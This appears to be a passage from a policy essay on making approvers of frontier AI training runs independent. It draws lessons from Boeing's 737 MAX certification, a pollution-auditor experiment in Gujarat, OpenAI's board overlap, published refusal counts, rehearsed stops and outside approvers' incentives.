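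### Boeing's employees as the regulator's approvers

Aviation offers a better-documented case of approvers who depended on the company they were checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down.

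During development, Boeing had increased how far the MCAS software could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to as much as 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA updated certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't. The equivalent in an AI approval would be a package that no longer matched the system being approved. A hash would have exposed Boeing's mismatch if somebody had compared it with the final software.

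A hash wouldn't have helped with the pressure on the approvers. The House of Representatives transport committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) includes results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the respondents who acted for the FAA, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots who flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the new one. Anyone who described MCAS as a major new function therefore risked costing the company a lot of money.

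Boeing and the committee disagreed about how far the problem spread. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The settlement described the misconduct as neither pervasive nor the work of senior managers. The committee blamed a wider pattern of production pressure, concealment and conflicts of interest. Congress acted on the committee's view in late 2020, when it gave the FAA a say over which employees may act on the agency's behalf and banned managers from unduly pressuring them.

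Officers who approve an AI training run today act only for their company, whereas Boeing's approvers at least acted on behalf of a regulator that could ground the aircraft.

### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays a checker can change what the checker reports. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

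Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Over two years, they worked with the regulator and 473 factories, of which they randomly assigned 233 to the new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
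3. A second team returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors had missed roughly seven of every eight violations. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

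The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An AI company that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller benefit. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Similarly, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank examiners have an effect because they are backed by government penalties, and doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies will achieve much without such backing.

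An approver's decision is also harder to check than a pollution reading, because a second team can measure the same chimney again but can't measure whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Gujarat system would therefore transfer most easily to the tests in an approval package. Random assignment, central payment and repeat testing could lead testers to report results more honestly, but approvers would still have to decide what to do about those results.

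### Giving a share to someone the company can't replace

The auditors in Gujarat were outsiders under both systems, so working outside the company doesn't by itself make an approver independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking who can dismiss her and who pays her pension. They also propose that all participating companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. The cost would be small by the industry's standards. Ten approvers at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost less than a day and a half of idle time on 100,000 H100 chips.

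Formally separate approvers can also be largely the same people. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its for-profit company, and each has its own board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, reports that only two of the foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. It acknowledges that this meets the minimum in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. If each board held one share of a key, the same nine people could vote on the use of both shares.

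Fixed terms would prevent a company from replacing approvers until one agrees. An approver might serve for three years, for example, and be removable only for misconduct. The independent body should decide what counts as misconduct, since a company could otherwise call a refusal misconduct. An approver who hopes to work for the company after her term has a reason to please it, so her contract should bar her from taking a job there for a few years. These arguments are based on incentives, and nobody has tested fixed terms for AI approvers.

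Industry has a longer history of protecting people who refuse. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish her for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the same protection for people who object to an AI decision. An approver's contract could guarantee her pay until the end of her term whatever she decides, and require an outside review of any disciplinary action taken within a year of a refusal. But a faulty car is easier to recognise than a dangerous model, and stopping a production line costs far less than cancelling a launch.

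Even secure and independent people may hesitate to use their power. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad authority over Credit Suisse and raised concerns about it for years. FINMA never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Counting refusals and rehearsing stops

A company could publish how many packages its approvers refused. A long run without refusals wouldn't prove that they approve everything, because even a careful approver who judges few packages can go a year without refusing any. Suppose an approver judges forty packages a year, each with a 5% chance of being bad, and she catches 90% of the bad ones and never refuses a good one. The chance that she refuses nothing all year is 0.955^40, or about one in six.

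Published counts would also change behaviour. An approver could refuse a trivial request to look tough, and a company could submit a package it expects to be refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because many stops may mean either alert supervision or poor work earlier on. They prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge. That figure would include problems the company fixed before anyone had to refuse, though the company would have some freedom over what it counted as a change. Publishing the reasons as well, with confidential details removed, would make both numbers harder to manipulate.

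Rehearsals test whether the stop works. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Once or twice a year, an approver could refuse to renew a real job without warning the engineers, while an observer recorded whether it stopped, how long that took and who tried to get round it. At $2.95 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips for an hour costs $295,000, and restarting the job takes additional time.

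A rehearsal would probably find technical faults, such as a cluster that keeps running after its approval expires. It would reveal less about commercial pressure, because everyone knows the run will soon resume. Engineers who wait patiently through an hour-long test may behave differently when an approver stops their launch for a month.

### Objections to outside approvers

Outsiders may not know enough to judge a frontier training run. They don't attend the meetings where engineers discuss their concerns, and the field changes every few months, so their knowledge quickly goes out of date. If an outside approver has to rely on the company's summary, her approval adds little, and she can be misled without noticing. Employee-like access, which some evaluators now have, reduces this problem, but an approver who spends more time among the staff is more likely to adopt their assumptions.

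An approver may also leak secrets, deliberately or through poor security. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through computing power. The Gujarat system would increase this risk, because an approver assigned at random might review one company's plans in March and its rival's in June. Assigning each approver to one company for her term would limit the leaks, and choosing her at random at the start would still stop the company from picking someone lenient. The company can also require her to read the package on its premises, as long as it doesn't control her key.

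Companies probably object most strongly that an outsider who bears none of the cost of delay will refuse too readily. Suppose, using invented figures, that refusing a run costs the company $100 million and that a disaster would do $10 billion of harm. Someone who counted both costs in full would refuse only when the chance of disaster exceeded 100 million ÷ 10 billion, or 1%.

| Approver | Cost of refusing that she counts | Harm that she counts | Refuses when the chance of disaster exceeds |
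|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Company officer, if the company would pay a tenth of the harm | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| Outsider who bears no cost of delay | $0 | $10 billion | 0% |

If both the officer and the outsider must approve a run, the outsider decides every case and refuses any run with the slightest risk. Real outsiders are unlikely to be this extreme, because most care about the benefits of AI and want their judgement taken seriously. But drug regulators show a similar tendency towards caution, because the public blames them much more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

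Paying the outsider less when she refuses would correct the imbalance in the table, but it would also bring back the dependence that the Gujarat system removed. It seems better to hold her accountable for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The company would include its estimate of the cost of delay in the package, and she would state what evidence would change her mind. The independent body would later review a sample of her approvals and refusals together.

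The US government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how hard it is to judge a refusal without such reasons. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in June 2026 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers because officials had concluded that the model's capabilities resembled those that led to the earlier restrictions on Anthropic. The government was an outside party with the power to refuse, and commercial pressure didn't stop it from using that power. But Fortune describes a process with few rules and little transparency, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether the officials prevented harm or needlessly held back a useful product.
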